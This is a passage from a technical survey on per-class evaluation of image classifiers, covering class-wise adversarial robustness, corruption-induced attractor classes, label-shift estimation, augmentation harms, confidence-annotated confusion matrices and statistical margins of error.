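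The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent. FRL adjusts each class's weight and attack budget, BAT adjusts the attacks to balance the classes, and WAT focuses on the worst class.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Worst class under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 | 47.0 | 18.8 |
| TRADES | 82.4 | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| FRL | 83.5 | 46.1 | 26.4 |
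| BAT | 86.5 | 44.9 | 21.9 |
| WAT | 80.1 | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| CODAT | 80.6 | 46.6 | 32.3 |

CODAT raised worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points over standard adversarial training while lowering robust accuracy by 0.4 points, a far better trade-off than Benz and colleagues got. It also lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, which a report on robustness alone would omit. Gains on one dataset may not carry over to another. In the same study, BAT improved worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it halved both worst-class accuracy, from 31.9% to 15.8%, and overall robust accuracy.

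Zhi and colleagues summarize this trade-off in a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which rises with relative gains in worst-class accuracy and falls with relative losses in average accuracy. I would avoid it when the worst class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, or one more image in 100, and scored 2.81. The 13.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 scored only 2.03.

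BAT separates two kinds of imbalance, which *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes as source-class and target-class fairness. The first concerns how easily an attack moves images out of each class, and the second concerns how often attacked images end up in each class. In a confusion matrix with true classes in rows, they correspond to the row totals and column totals of the off-diagonal cells, and worst-class accuracy captures only the row totals.

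### Penalizing the confusion matrix

Reweighting relies on the training images to identify the weak classes. Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class in training can differ from the weakest class in testing, and that two reweighting methods made this mismatch worse. They instead penalize the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, $\lVert C \rVert_2$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

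The spectral norm of a confusion matrix, with the diagonal set to zero, is larger when errors are concentrated in a few classes. If a ten-class network has an error rate of 45% in every class, spread evenly over the other nine, the norm is 0.45. If instead five classes have error rates of 90%, each spread evenly over the other four, and the remaining five have no errors, the average error rate is still 45% but the norm is 0.90.

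The norm also limits the worst-class error:

$$\lVert C \rVert_1 \le \nu\,\lVert C \rVert_2, \qquad \nu \le \sqrt{K}$$

This is because the sum of a column's $K$ entries is at most $\sqrt{K}$ times its Euclidean length, and no column can be longer than the spectral norm. For ten classes, $\nu$ could be as high as 3.2, which would make the bound rather loose. In a million randomly generated ten-class matrices, Jin and colleagues found an average $\nu$ of 1.06 and a maximum of 1.16. Real matrices are not random, though, and $\nu$ would be exactly 3 if only one class had errors and they were spread evenly over the other nine.

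The full result extends this from training images to new ones. With high probability, the worst-class error on new attacked images is at most $\nu$ times the spectral norm on attacked training data, plus a term that shrinks as the smallest class gets more images. That term also includes the product of the norms of all the network's layers, so it can be very large for a deep network. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to use the penalty than as a guarantee.

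A network can't learn directly from the counts in a confusion matrix, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves every count unchanged. Jin and colleagues therefore replace each count with the average loss of the images in that cell. They calculate how much each cell contributes to the spectral norm, then reduce the loss most strongly in the cells that contribute most. Benz and colleagues tried using the matrix as a penalty in 2020, but it either hurt accuracy badly or did little for the weak classes.

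The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent. The second starting network used AWP, which perturbs both the network's weights and the images during training. FAAL is another recent method that trains against an unfavourable mix of classes.

| Starting network | Further training | Robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| TRADES | FRL, 80 passes | 50.0 | 35.4 |
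| TRADES | FAAL, 2 passes | 52.5 | 35.4 |
| TRADES | Spectral penalty, 2 passes | 53.5 | 36.3 |
| TRADES with AWP | None | 56.2 | 25.8 |
| TRADES with AWP | FAAL, 2 passes | 53.9 | 37.0 |
| TRADES with AWP | Spectral penalty, 2 passes | 54.5 | 37.6 |

For the first network, the penalty improved both figures, so a fairer network doesn't have to be less robust overall. For the second, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.7 points. The gains over no further training are large, but the lead over FAAL in the worst class is less than one point. With 1,000 images per class, a recall near 36% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

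The improvement was much smaller on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the penalty raised worst-class accuracy from 0% to 4%, which is two of the 50 test images in a class.

Other recent methods aim to improve overall robustness but also report per-class results. Amerehi and Healy extend the labels used in adversarial training so that the network also learns to recognize altered images. On ImageNet, this cut the error under PGD from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation between classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points. The resulting accuracy of 67.3% is suspiciously high, since a more conventional ResNet-50 on RobustBench reaches 35.0% under AutoAttack with about half the perturbation budget. Amerehi and Healy ran only a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack might well find many more errors. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial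 Robustness* (2026) reports gains for both the easy and the hard classes of CIFAR-10 from a method that limits the influence of hard training examples.

### Scoring classes without an attack

Running AutoAttack on every candidate model is slow. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, estimate the robustness of each class from the classifier's probabilities on unattacked images, which an image generator supplies. The score for an image $x$ with true class $y$ is

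$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Bigl(p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j,\; 0\Bigr)$$

If the true class has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the score is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero. A class's score is the average over its images.

Shah and colleagues applied this to 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four, which agrees well with the results from attacks. The overall scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The correlation rose to 0.87 after they chose the temperature that made the scores agree best with clean accuracy.

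Shah and colleagues describe $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter the prediction. But the score depends on confidence. With softmax probabilities, a very small temperature would give every correctly classified image the maximum score of 1.25 without making any of them harder to attack. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose for poorly calibrated models. I would use the scores to compare classes within one model and not read them as distances.

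The same dependence affects their conclusion that more robust models treat classes less equally. They measure inequality both by the gap between the best and worst class scores and by the Gini coefficient, an economic measure that divides the average difference between pairs of classes by twice the mean. Three of the models show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean score | Best–worst gap | Gini coefficient | Worst-class score |
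|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin, larger network with extra data | 78.8% | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 |
| Augustin 2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 |
| Wu 2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 |

Shah and colleagues call Wu 2020 the fairest model because it has the smallest gap, but by the Gini coefficient it is the least equal of the three. Its best class scores more than three times as high as its worst, while the ratio in the first model is about two. Wu 2020's gap is small because all its scores are low, even though its robust accuracy is slightly higher than Augustin 2020's.

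Sampling error also makes close rankings uncertain. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues can guarantee with 95% confidence that all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values. In the four models where dog came last, its score was at most 0.015 below cat's, so we can't tell from the guarantee which of the two is weaker. The method is best suited to screening many models with little compute and identifying classes to attack more thoroughly. It doesn't produce the wrong labels needed for a confusion matrix under attack.

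## Which classes fail under corruption and real-world change

Noise, blur and new cameras can cause errors that are spread very unevenly across classes, even though they don't target any particular class. Some corruptions lead a classifier to give the same wrong label to images of many different classes. Comparing the rows of the confusion matrices for the original and changed images shows which classes lost correct predictions. Testers also need the column totals to see whether the errors were concentrated in one predicted label.

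### What the column totals add

In a confusion matrix with true classes in rows, each column total is the number of images the classifier assigned to that class. Dividing the column's diagonal cell by this total gives the class's precision, the share of predictions of that class that are right. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and frogs, first clean and then with heavy noise.

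| True class | Clean: cat | Clean: dog | Clean: frog | Noisy: cat | Noisy: dog | Noisy: frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 85 | 12 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Dog | 11 | 86 | 3 | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Frog | 2 | 2 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Column total | 98 | 100 | 102 | 51 | 46 | 203 |

Noise lowers accuracy from 89% to 58%. Recall for frogs rises from 96% to 98%, but precision falls from 94% to 48% because the classifier now labels two-thirds of all the images as frogs. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.95 to 0.65 for frogs. A list of class recalls alone would make frog look like the one class that noise doesn't affect. The classifier finds only 40% of the noisy cats, but 78% of the noisy images it labels as cats are cats, so the "cat" label is more trustworthy than the recall suggests.

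The clean confusion matrix would not have predicted this, because on clean images the classifier mistakes cats for dogs four times as often as for frogs. The clean confusions were a good guide to the wrong labels cats received under adversarial attack, but a corruption can cause a confusion that hardly occurred on clean images.

### Corruptions that pull images into one class

Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Dog was the weakest class under most corruptions, and it did far worse than the others under frost and pixelation. Under Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 41.6%. The network labelled many noisy images from other classes as class 7, and recall for class 7 was strikingly high.

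The paper names only two of its numbered classes, 4 for cat and 6 for dog. These match CIFAR-10's standard order (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) only if counting starts at one, so class 7 is frog. Counting from zero, as most software does, would make it horse. The paper also lists eight accuracies for nine test conditions, so it is not certain which accuracy belongs to which condition. The 41.6% figure is probably for Gaussian noise, because it is the lowest and appears in that condition's place in the list.

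Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) later found the same pattern with other networks in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They averaged the predictions of four very different networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption. Strong noise often raised the share of predictions for frog, and blur often raised the share for cat. They call these "attractor classes". Which class attracts the errors depends on the dataset as well as the corruption. Changing the brightness barely affected the balance of labels on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it shifted predictions for handwritten digits towards 8, and rotation shifted them towards 2.

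Noise may cause these confusions by making images of different classes look alike. Random black and white pixels can close the gaps in a handwritten 5, making it look like an 8. A bird in heavy noise can resemble a frog photographed among leaves. These examples make the pattern plausible, but they don't prove that the networks rely on such features.

Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, offer a more general explanation and a way to test it. They studied CLIP on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Each corrupted test set has 1,000 images per class, but their histograms of predicted classes show some labels far above that number. They summarize the imbalance as the distance between the predicted shares of the classes, $p_c$, and the true shares, $q_c$:

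$$L_1 = \sum_{c=1}^{K} |p_c - q_c|$$

They use the average probability that the model gives class $c$ as $p_c$. If we use predicted labels instead, the distance in the example above is 0.01 on clean images and 0.69 on noisy ones. Half of this distance can't exceed the error rate, because each wrong prediction moves an image from one column to another. But a distance of zero doesn't imply accurate predictions. A classifier that labelled every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat would have perfectly balanced columns.

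Their explanation is that a corruption adds a similar component to every image's features, and this component happens to resemble certain classes. To remove it, they cut the images in a test batch into patches and shuffle the patches into new images that contain the corruption but no recognizable objects. They then subtract a multiple of these images' average features from each real image's features. This reduced the imbalance under all 15 corruptions and raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6%. They chose the multiple that gave the best results, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but the consistent fall in imbalance supports their explanation.

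A common alternative is to make dozens of altered copies of each test image and combine the most confident predictions. Three methods that use such copies reached 62.2% to 63.7% accuracy, higher than subtraction alone. But Deng and colleagues found that this approach increased the imbalance under 11 of the 15 corruptions. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the remaining errors become more concentrated in a few labels.

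Concentrated errors are especially harmful when a model keeps learning from its own predictions. Tent, which adjusts a model during testing to make it more certain of its predictions, treats those predictions as correct. Under Gaussian noise, the imbalance grew as Tent processed more images. Accuracy improved briefly and then collapsed, averaging only 27.5% over the test set. Combining Tent with the subtraction method kept the imbalance lower and prevented the collapse.

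### A one-way error shared by ten models

Classifiers can also mistake one class for just one other. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) studied Salinas, a hyperspectral image of farmland with 16 land-cover classes. Researchers usually pick training and test pixels from it at random, so many test pixels are next to a training pixel and nearly identical to it. The study instead separated the two sets in space and tested ten models, from a random forest to recent neural networks. With equal amounts of training data, the average F1 over classes was 0.926 with random selection and 0.779 with spatial separation.

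In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, giving 17,790 wrong predictions. In 14,842 of these (83%), a model labelled a class 8 pixel as class 15. Only 424 were class 15 pixels labelled as class 8. The affected class 8 pixels made up 17.6% of that class's test pixels. Faghih and colleagues don't name the two classes, but in the dataset's usual numbering they are untrained grapes and untrained vineyard, so the confusion is unsurprising.

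The one-way confusion is more surprising. Under attack, cats and dogs were mistaken for each other about equally often, and such confusions mostly cancel in the column totals. Here, one column total grows while the other shrinks. The models could not have learned the error from neighbouring pixels, because none of the image patches they were given around a pixel of one class contained the other class. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes have ambiguous spectra.

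Ambiguity explains why the models confuse the classes but not why nearly all of them err in the same direction. A classifier that cannot separate two classes would normally favour the more common one. Class 8 has about a fifth of the test pixels and appears to be the largest class, so errors should go towards it rather than away from it. The part of class 8 used for training may not represent the rest. The study repeated its training five times, and all ten models missed 1,156 of the pixels every time, but every run used the same division of the same scene. Testing another division would show whether the crops or the split caused the direction of the errors.

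### Video frames, where most classes suffer

Some real-world changes cause errors across many classes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested models on 1,109 video frames showing 30 classes, each grouped with neighbouring frames from within about 0.3 seconds. Human reviewers removed neighbours that looked noticeably different. Each model was scored on its worst frame in each group, so one wrong prediction made the whole group count as a failure.

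The best network lost 14.4 percentage points of accuracy overall, and the median loss for a class was 14.0. Lions and monkeys were particularly hard, but most classes lost accuracy. On a second video dataset, the overall loss was 8.9 points and the median class loss was 6.7, which suggests that a few classes lost considerably more than the rest.

Comparing losses class by class is a better way to tell whether the damage was even than checking that the median is close to the average. If three classes lost 0, 14 and 28 points, the median and average would both be 14. The class-by-class comparison rests on few images, though. With an average of 37 groups per class, a 14-point loss is about five groups and has a standard error of nearly six points.

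### Lost detail and misleading cues

A column of the confusion matrix can grow for at least three reasons. The change in the data may have removed the details that distinguish similar classes, the classifier may rely on a misleading cue such as the background, or the column's class may be more common in the new data. The matrix can suggest one of these causes, but confirming it takes further tests.

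Lost detail typically causes confusion between classes that already look alike, and the confusion gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. In one example from Islam and colleagues, lowering the contrast of a dog photograph gradually hides the fur, snout and ears until only a silhouette remains, which looks like a black cat. A tester can check whether lost detail is the cause by training a new classifier on labelled images with the same corruption. If the new classifier separates the classes well, the information was still there and the original classifier had not learned to use it. If the new classifier fails too, the detail is probably gone, though a better classifier might still find it.

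Misleading cues are harder to spot because they often affect only part of a class. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort faces into "old" and "young" using data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. The network tended to fail on older women and younger men. A two-class confusion matrix would show old faces labelled as young and young faces labelled as old, but not that gender was involved.

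They looked for such hidden groups in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it wasn't trained on.
2. Represent each image by its CLIP features.
3. Within each true class, fit a simple linear model that predicts from these features whether the classifier gets the image right.
4. Look at the images, or short captions, that this model considers most likely to be wrong.

Only 33% of the faces showed older women or younger men, but these groups made up 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors. On CIFAR-10, for a network trained on a fifth of the data, the method identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard and brown cats as easy. The "cat" row of a confusion matrix averages over the hard and easy cats. To test whether grass causes the errors, a tester could replace the background and see whether the predictions change.

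These causes can be hard to separate in crop photographs. Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026), in *AgriPath*, tested models on 65 combinations of crop and disease, photographed in laboratories and in fields. Two convolutional networks trained only on laboratory images had average F1 scores of about 97 out of 100 on new laboratory images, but 4.3 and 6.3 on field images. The laboratory images have uniform backgrounds and lighting, so the networks may have relied on cues that don't exist in a field.

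A ResNet-50 trained on both laboratory and field images did worst on common rust of corn, which it mostly mistook for a leaf-spot disease of the same crop. In one field photograph, dead patches and holes dominated the leaf, and the network gave leaf spot a probability of about 66% and rust 28%. This looks like confusion between similar symptoms rather than an effect of the background. But the confusion matrix combines laboratory and field images, so it can't show whether moving to the field caused the confusion. Separate matrices would be more useful if there were enough images, but only 20 of the 65 classes had at least 11 field images in the test set, and none had more than 23.

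### When classes become more or less common

A classifier can also predict a class more often because that class has become more common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Even without labels for the January scans, developers can estimate the true rate from these predictions and a confusion matrix from the original data.

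Let $R_{kj}$ be the share of class $k$'s images that the classifier labels as class $j$, measured on held-out labelled data. If $q_k$ is the unknown new share of class $k$, the share of predictions that go to class $j$ should be

$$u_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,R_{kj}$$

The tester can count each $u_j$ without any new labels. That leaves $K$ equations with $K$ unknowns. With two classes, the solution is

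$$q = \frac{u - f}{s - f}$$

where $u$ is the share of positive predictions, $s$ the share of true cases the classifier detects and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Suppose the pneumonia classifier detects 60% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. It would then have predicted pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients in the original data. In January, the estimate is (0.05 − 0.0004) / (0.60 − 0.0004), or 8.3%. The true rate is higher than the 5% predicted because the classifier misses many cases.

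The method needs only the predicted labels, so it works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. But the matrix must be invertible, so the classifier must distinguish the classes at least somewhat. If $s$ and $f$ were equal, the formula would divide by zero. If they were 0.60 and 0.50, an error of one percentage point in $u$ would change the estimate by ten points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it.

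*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One builds the confusion matrix from the classifier's probabilities instead of its top predictions. The other chooses the class shares that make the new data most likely, treating the classifier's probabilities as the true ones. Calibration therefore matters for the second method but not for the original.

All of these methods assume that images within each class look the same as before and only the proportions of the classes have changed. This assumption, known as label shift, is reasonable for a winter outbreak if the disease still looks the same on an X-ray and the hospital still uses the same scanner. It is false for image corruption, and the methods give no warning. In the earlier example, each class made up one-third of the noisy images, but the classifier labelled 17% of them as cats, 15% as dogs and 68%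 as frogs. Combining these shares with the clean matrix gives a plausible but wrong estimate of 17% cats, 14% dogs and 70% frogs.

Checking a few images by hand would reveal the mistake. If 70% of the images really showed frogs, about 99% of those the classifier labelled "frog" would be frogs, but only 48% are. A person who checked 20 of them would expect to find about ten errors instead of almost none. Lipton and colleagues also propose a statistical test that compares the predicted class shares in the old and new data. The test can detect that something has changed, but attributing the change to class proportions again requires assuming label shift.

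### Classes harmed by data augmentation

Developers often try to make a classifier more robust with data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of images. This can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) examines random cropping, which cuts out part of an image and enlarges it. The strongest setting tested, also the usual default, allows crops as small as 8% of the image. It improves average accuracy on ImageNet, but earlier studies had reported that it lowered accuracy for some classes by as much as 20%.

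Ambiguous labels explain much of this harm. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects or fit more than one class, but each has only one original label. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting any reasonable label as correct.

| Measure of harm from strong cropping | Original labels | Labels accepting several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classes losing more than 4 points | 83 | 37 |
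| Average loss in the 50 classes hurt most under the original labels | 5 points | 1 point |

With the original labels, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% with mild cropping to 47% with the strongest cropping, but with the more generous labels, the strongest cropping gave the best result. The remaining losses are also somewhat uncertain. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a four-point loss is two images. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured each loss from the best result at any cropping strength, which tends to overstate losses because the best result may be partly luck.

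Some of the harm is real, though, and the columns help explain it. A small crop of a car may show little except a wheel, but its training label is still "car". The network learns to label wheels as cars, which lowers recall for wheels and adds wrong predictions to the car column. Kirichenko and colleagues weakened the cropping for classes like "car", which were gaining false predictions, and raised accuracy in the affected classes by 2.5%. Someone who looked only at recall would instead weaken the cropping for wheels, but when earlier researchers tried that kind of remedy, the harmed classes kept getting worse.

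*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the harm from augmentation by how much it widens the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracies. This makes training methods easy to compare, but someone relying on it would identify "wheel" as the problem and overlook the need to change how the network learns about cars.

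## Combining accuracy, confidence and confusions in one report

A tester can add confidence to a confusion matrix by writing the classifier's mean confidence on the images in each cell next to that cell's count. The table then shows how often the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog and its average confidence when it does.

### Confidence for each kind of mistake

Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of images of class $i$ that the classifier labels as class $j$, and $c_{ij}$ their mean confidence. With $n$ test images, an error rate of $e$ and a mean confidence of $c_W$ on wrong predictions,

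$$c_W\,e = \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{N_{ij}}{n}\,c_{ij}$$

The left side is how much wrong predictions add to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The right side splits that amount by type of mistake.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation* is a worked example for CIFAR-10, produced with the institute's web tool, Robuscope. The classifier has an accuracy of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.04. The next table lists its six most common confusions, then the three with the highest mean confidence. The counts assume the standard test set of 1,000 images per class, which fits the published percentages.

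| True class | Predicted class | Images, of 1,000 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 168 | 68% |
| Dog | Cat | 98 | 65% |
| Bird | Deer | 85 | 67% |
| Automobile | Truck | 64 | 78% |
| Bird | Airplane | 59 | 71% |
| Airplane | Ship | 56 | 79% |
| Dog | Ship | at most 51 | 90.7% |
| Automobile | Bird | at most 51 | 87.3% |
| Airplane | Automobile | at most 51 | 84.6% |

The classifier mislabels 342 cats, so its recall for cats is about 66%. Dogs make up 49.1% of those wrong labels.

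Fraunhofer IKS strongly advises the developer to address the 90.7% confidence on dogs labelled as ships, but doesn't say how many images that figure is based on. There are at most 51, because the pair isn't among the ten most common confusions and the tenth has 51 images. The true number is probably much lower, and could even be one. The top ten account for 746 of the 1,668 errors, which leaves 922 for the other 80 cells, an average of about 12 each.

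Ranking cells by mean confidence tends to put nearly empty ones at the top. In 17% of this classifier's wrong predictions, the top class led the runner-up by more than 80 percentage points. If those predictions were spread evenly over the cells, a cell with one image would have about a one-in-six chance of a mean confidence above 80%, while a cell with 168 images would have almost no chance. The tester should print the count beside every mean and look at the images in the small cells, which may turn up a wrong label or an odd photograph.

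Even in a cell with many examples, the mean confidence doesn't determine how many errors would pass a threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, anywhere from about 14 to all 168 of the cats labelled as dogs could pass. The low figure applies if a few have a confidence of 1 and the rest fall just short of 0.65. At 0.90, between zero and about 113 could pass. A report for someone who plans to use a threshold should therefore include the number of predictions above it in each cell.

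The overall ECE also hides differences between classes. The ECE is 0.11 for cat and 0.10 for bird, but 0.01 for truck. It is unclear from the results page whether these figures group images by true class or by predicted class, and the choice matters. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images as cats with confidence 0.7, and 70 of them are cats and 30 are dogs. Its "cat" label is perfectly calibrated. Grouping by true class, however, separates the 70 cats, where every prediction is right and the gap is 0.3, from the 30 dogs, where every prediction is wrong and the gap is 0.7. Grouping by predicted class is more useful in practice, because the user sees the predicted label but not the true class.

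Robuscope also reports "prediction stability", the average gap in confidence between the top class and the runner-up. It is 0.85 for correct predictions and 0.44 for wrong ones. Fraunhofer IKS presents this as a sign of robustness, but temperature scaling would change the number without making the classifier any easier or harder to fool. The example also contains no attacked or corrupted images, so to test robustness, a tester would have to repeat the whole analysis for each attack or corruption and compare the results with the clean ones.

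### From confusions to expected harm

A common mistake can be harmless and a rare one expensive. To account for this, the developer needs a table of costs, where $C_{ij}$ is the cost of labelling an image of class $i$ as class $j$. If the system sends images with confidence below a threshold $\tau$ to a person, the expected harm per image is

$$H(\tau) = \sum_{i} q_i \Bigl[\,\sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}\,r_{ij}(\tau) + \rho\,u_i(\tau)\Bigr]$$

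Here $q_i$ is the share of class $i$ among the images the system will receive, $r_{ij}(\tau)$ is the share of class $i$ that the classifier labels as $j$ with confidence at least $\tau$, and $u_i(\tau)$ is the share of class $i$ that goes to a person for review. Each review costs $\rho$, and the formula assumes that the reviewer is always right.

With no threshold, the Robuscope classifier labels 16.8% of cats as dogs and 5.6% of airplanes as ships. If each cat error has a harm of 1 and each airplane error a harm of 10, the average harm is 0.168 per cat and 0.56 per airplane. But if 20% of the images show cats and only 5% show airplanes, the cat error does slightly more harm overall, at 0.034 per image compared with 0.028. A developer who measures harm on a balanced test set can therefore fix the wrong confusion.

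The threshold matters just as much. The next table uses Fraunhofer IKS's figures for the same classifier and assumes a penalty of 10 for every accepted error. The last two columns give the total penalty per 1,000 images.

| Confidence required | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Reviewed | Cost if a review costs 1 | Cost if a review costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 1,668 | 1,668 |
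| 0.585 | 78.3% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 1,134 | 1,594 |
| 0.650 | 75.9% | 8.3% | 15.8% | 991 | 1,621 |
| 1.000 | 12.6% | 0% | 87.4% | 874 | 4,370 |

A threshold of 0.65 halves the number of accepted errors. With cheap reviews, though, it costs only slightly less than having a person check every image, which would cost 1,000. With expensive reviews, a threshold of 0.585 is the best of the four, but it saves only about 4% compared with having no threshold.

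If the confidences are well calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold without such a table. Accepting a prediction with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, so it costs less than a review, which costs $\rho$, when $p$ is above $1 - \rho/10$. The threshold is 0.9 for a review cost of 1 and 0.5 for a review cost of 5. But if a classifier's "cat" predictions are overconfident by 0.11, those with a stated confidence of 0.9 are wrong 21% of the time, and accepting one costs 2.1 on average, more than the review cost of 1.

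When some mistakes are more harmful than others, the predicted class may not be the best one to act on. Suppose a malware detector gives a program a 97% chance of being benign, and the loss is 100 for missing a malicious program and 1 for a false alarm. Letting the program run has an expected loss of 3, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.97. The detector should block the program, as long as the estimated 3% chance that it is malicious is accurate.

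Whether a defence is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues warn that when attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 85% and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 50%. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when more than one input in six comes from an attacker. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as one on a clean input, the threshold falls to about one in 50.

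### A detector of AI-generated images under attack

An experiment by Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, shows how differently the measures can respond to the same attack. They trained detectors to tell photographs from images made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their main detector adds a small trained layer to CLIP. They attacked only the fake images, using PGD to alter a strip along the bottom or top that covered 22% of the height. No pixel changed by more than 16/255. They optimized the changes to survive the resizing, compression and screenshots that an image shared online would go through.

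The table gives their results for the bottom strip, with 95% intervals in brackets where they report them.

| Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, fake against real | 0.997 (0.993–1.000) | 0.938 (0.914–0.961) |
| Accuracy | 99.2% (98.3–100) | 82.0% (78.3–85.8) |
| Fakes labelled as real | 1.0% (0–2.6) | 35.6% (28.9–42.2) |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.251 |

The AUC here is the AUROC for separating fakes from photographs, not right predictions from wrong ones. It does not depend on the detector's cut-off for calling an image fake. If an attack lowered every fake's score from 0.95 to 0.40 while every photograph scored 0.05, the AUC would still be 1, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would classify every fake as a photograph. A lower cut-off would catch more of the attacked fakes in this experiment, but it would also flag more photographs, and an attacker who learned of it could push the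 scores lower still.

Almost all the errors under attack are in one cell of the confusion matrix, fakes classified as real. The widths of the intervals imply a test set of about 400 images, half of them fake. On that basis, the detector missed 71 of 200 fakes under attack, compared with two before it, and mislabelled about one photograph both times. Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of fakes. On a website where 5% of images are fakes, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 97.8% under attack, and the site's operator might not notice that a third of the fakes were getting through.

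Budhkar and colleagues describe the rise in ECE as a "calibration collapse" in which the detector becomes confidently wrong. But the detector was already poorly calibrated on clean images, with an ECE of 0.167. At 99.2% accuracy, overconfidence can add at most 0.008 to the ECE, so the detector must have been underconfident, with a mean confidence of about 0.84 or lower on the images it got right. On attacked images, where accuracy was 82%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.18 of the 0.251 ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. These bounds assume that the ECE and accuracy come from the same images. Reporting mean confidence separately for right and wrong predictions would have made the change much clearer.

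The paper's summary of the same kind of attack gives different numbers: an AUC of 0.705, an accuracy of 88.5% and 78% of fakes passing as real. These can't all be right for a balanced test set, because accuracy can't exceed 61% if 78% of the fakes pass. A published confusion matrix in counts would let readers resolve such inconsistencies themselves.

### How much could be chance

If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent images right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

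$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Measured value | Images | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 52.1% overall accuracy | 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| 26.2% recall for one class | 1,000 | ±2.7 |
| 50% recall for one class | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 50% recall for one class | 50 | ±13.9 |

The second row gives the recall for attacked cats in the TRADES network, and the last row has as many images per class as ImageNet's validation set. With that many images, a class with a measured recall of 50% could have a true recall anywhere from the high thirties to the low sixties.

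The formula is unreliable for rare confusions. For one error in 50 images, it gives 2% ± 3.9 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.4% to 10.5%. If a cell is empty, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 6% with 50 images, so an empty cell is weak evidence that the confusion never happens.

Comparing two models on the same images needs a different calculation, the McNemar test, which uses only the images that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't. It counts these images for each model, then divides the squared difference between the two counts by their total. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose model A correctly classifies 18 more of 1,000 cats than model B. If A alone is right on 20 cats and B alone on two, the result is 14.7 and the advantage is convincing. If the counts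 are 60 and 42, the result is 3.2 and the advantage could easily be chance. The same test works for one model before and after a corruption.

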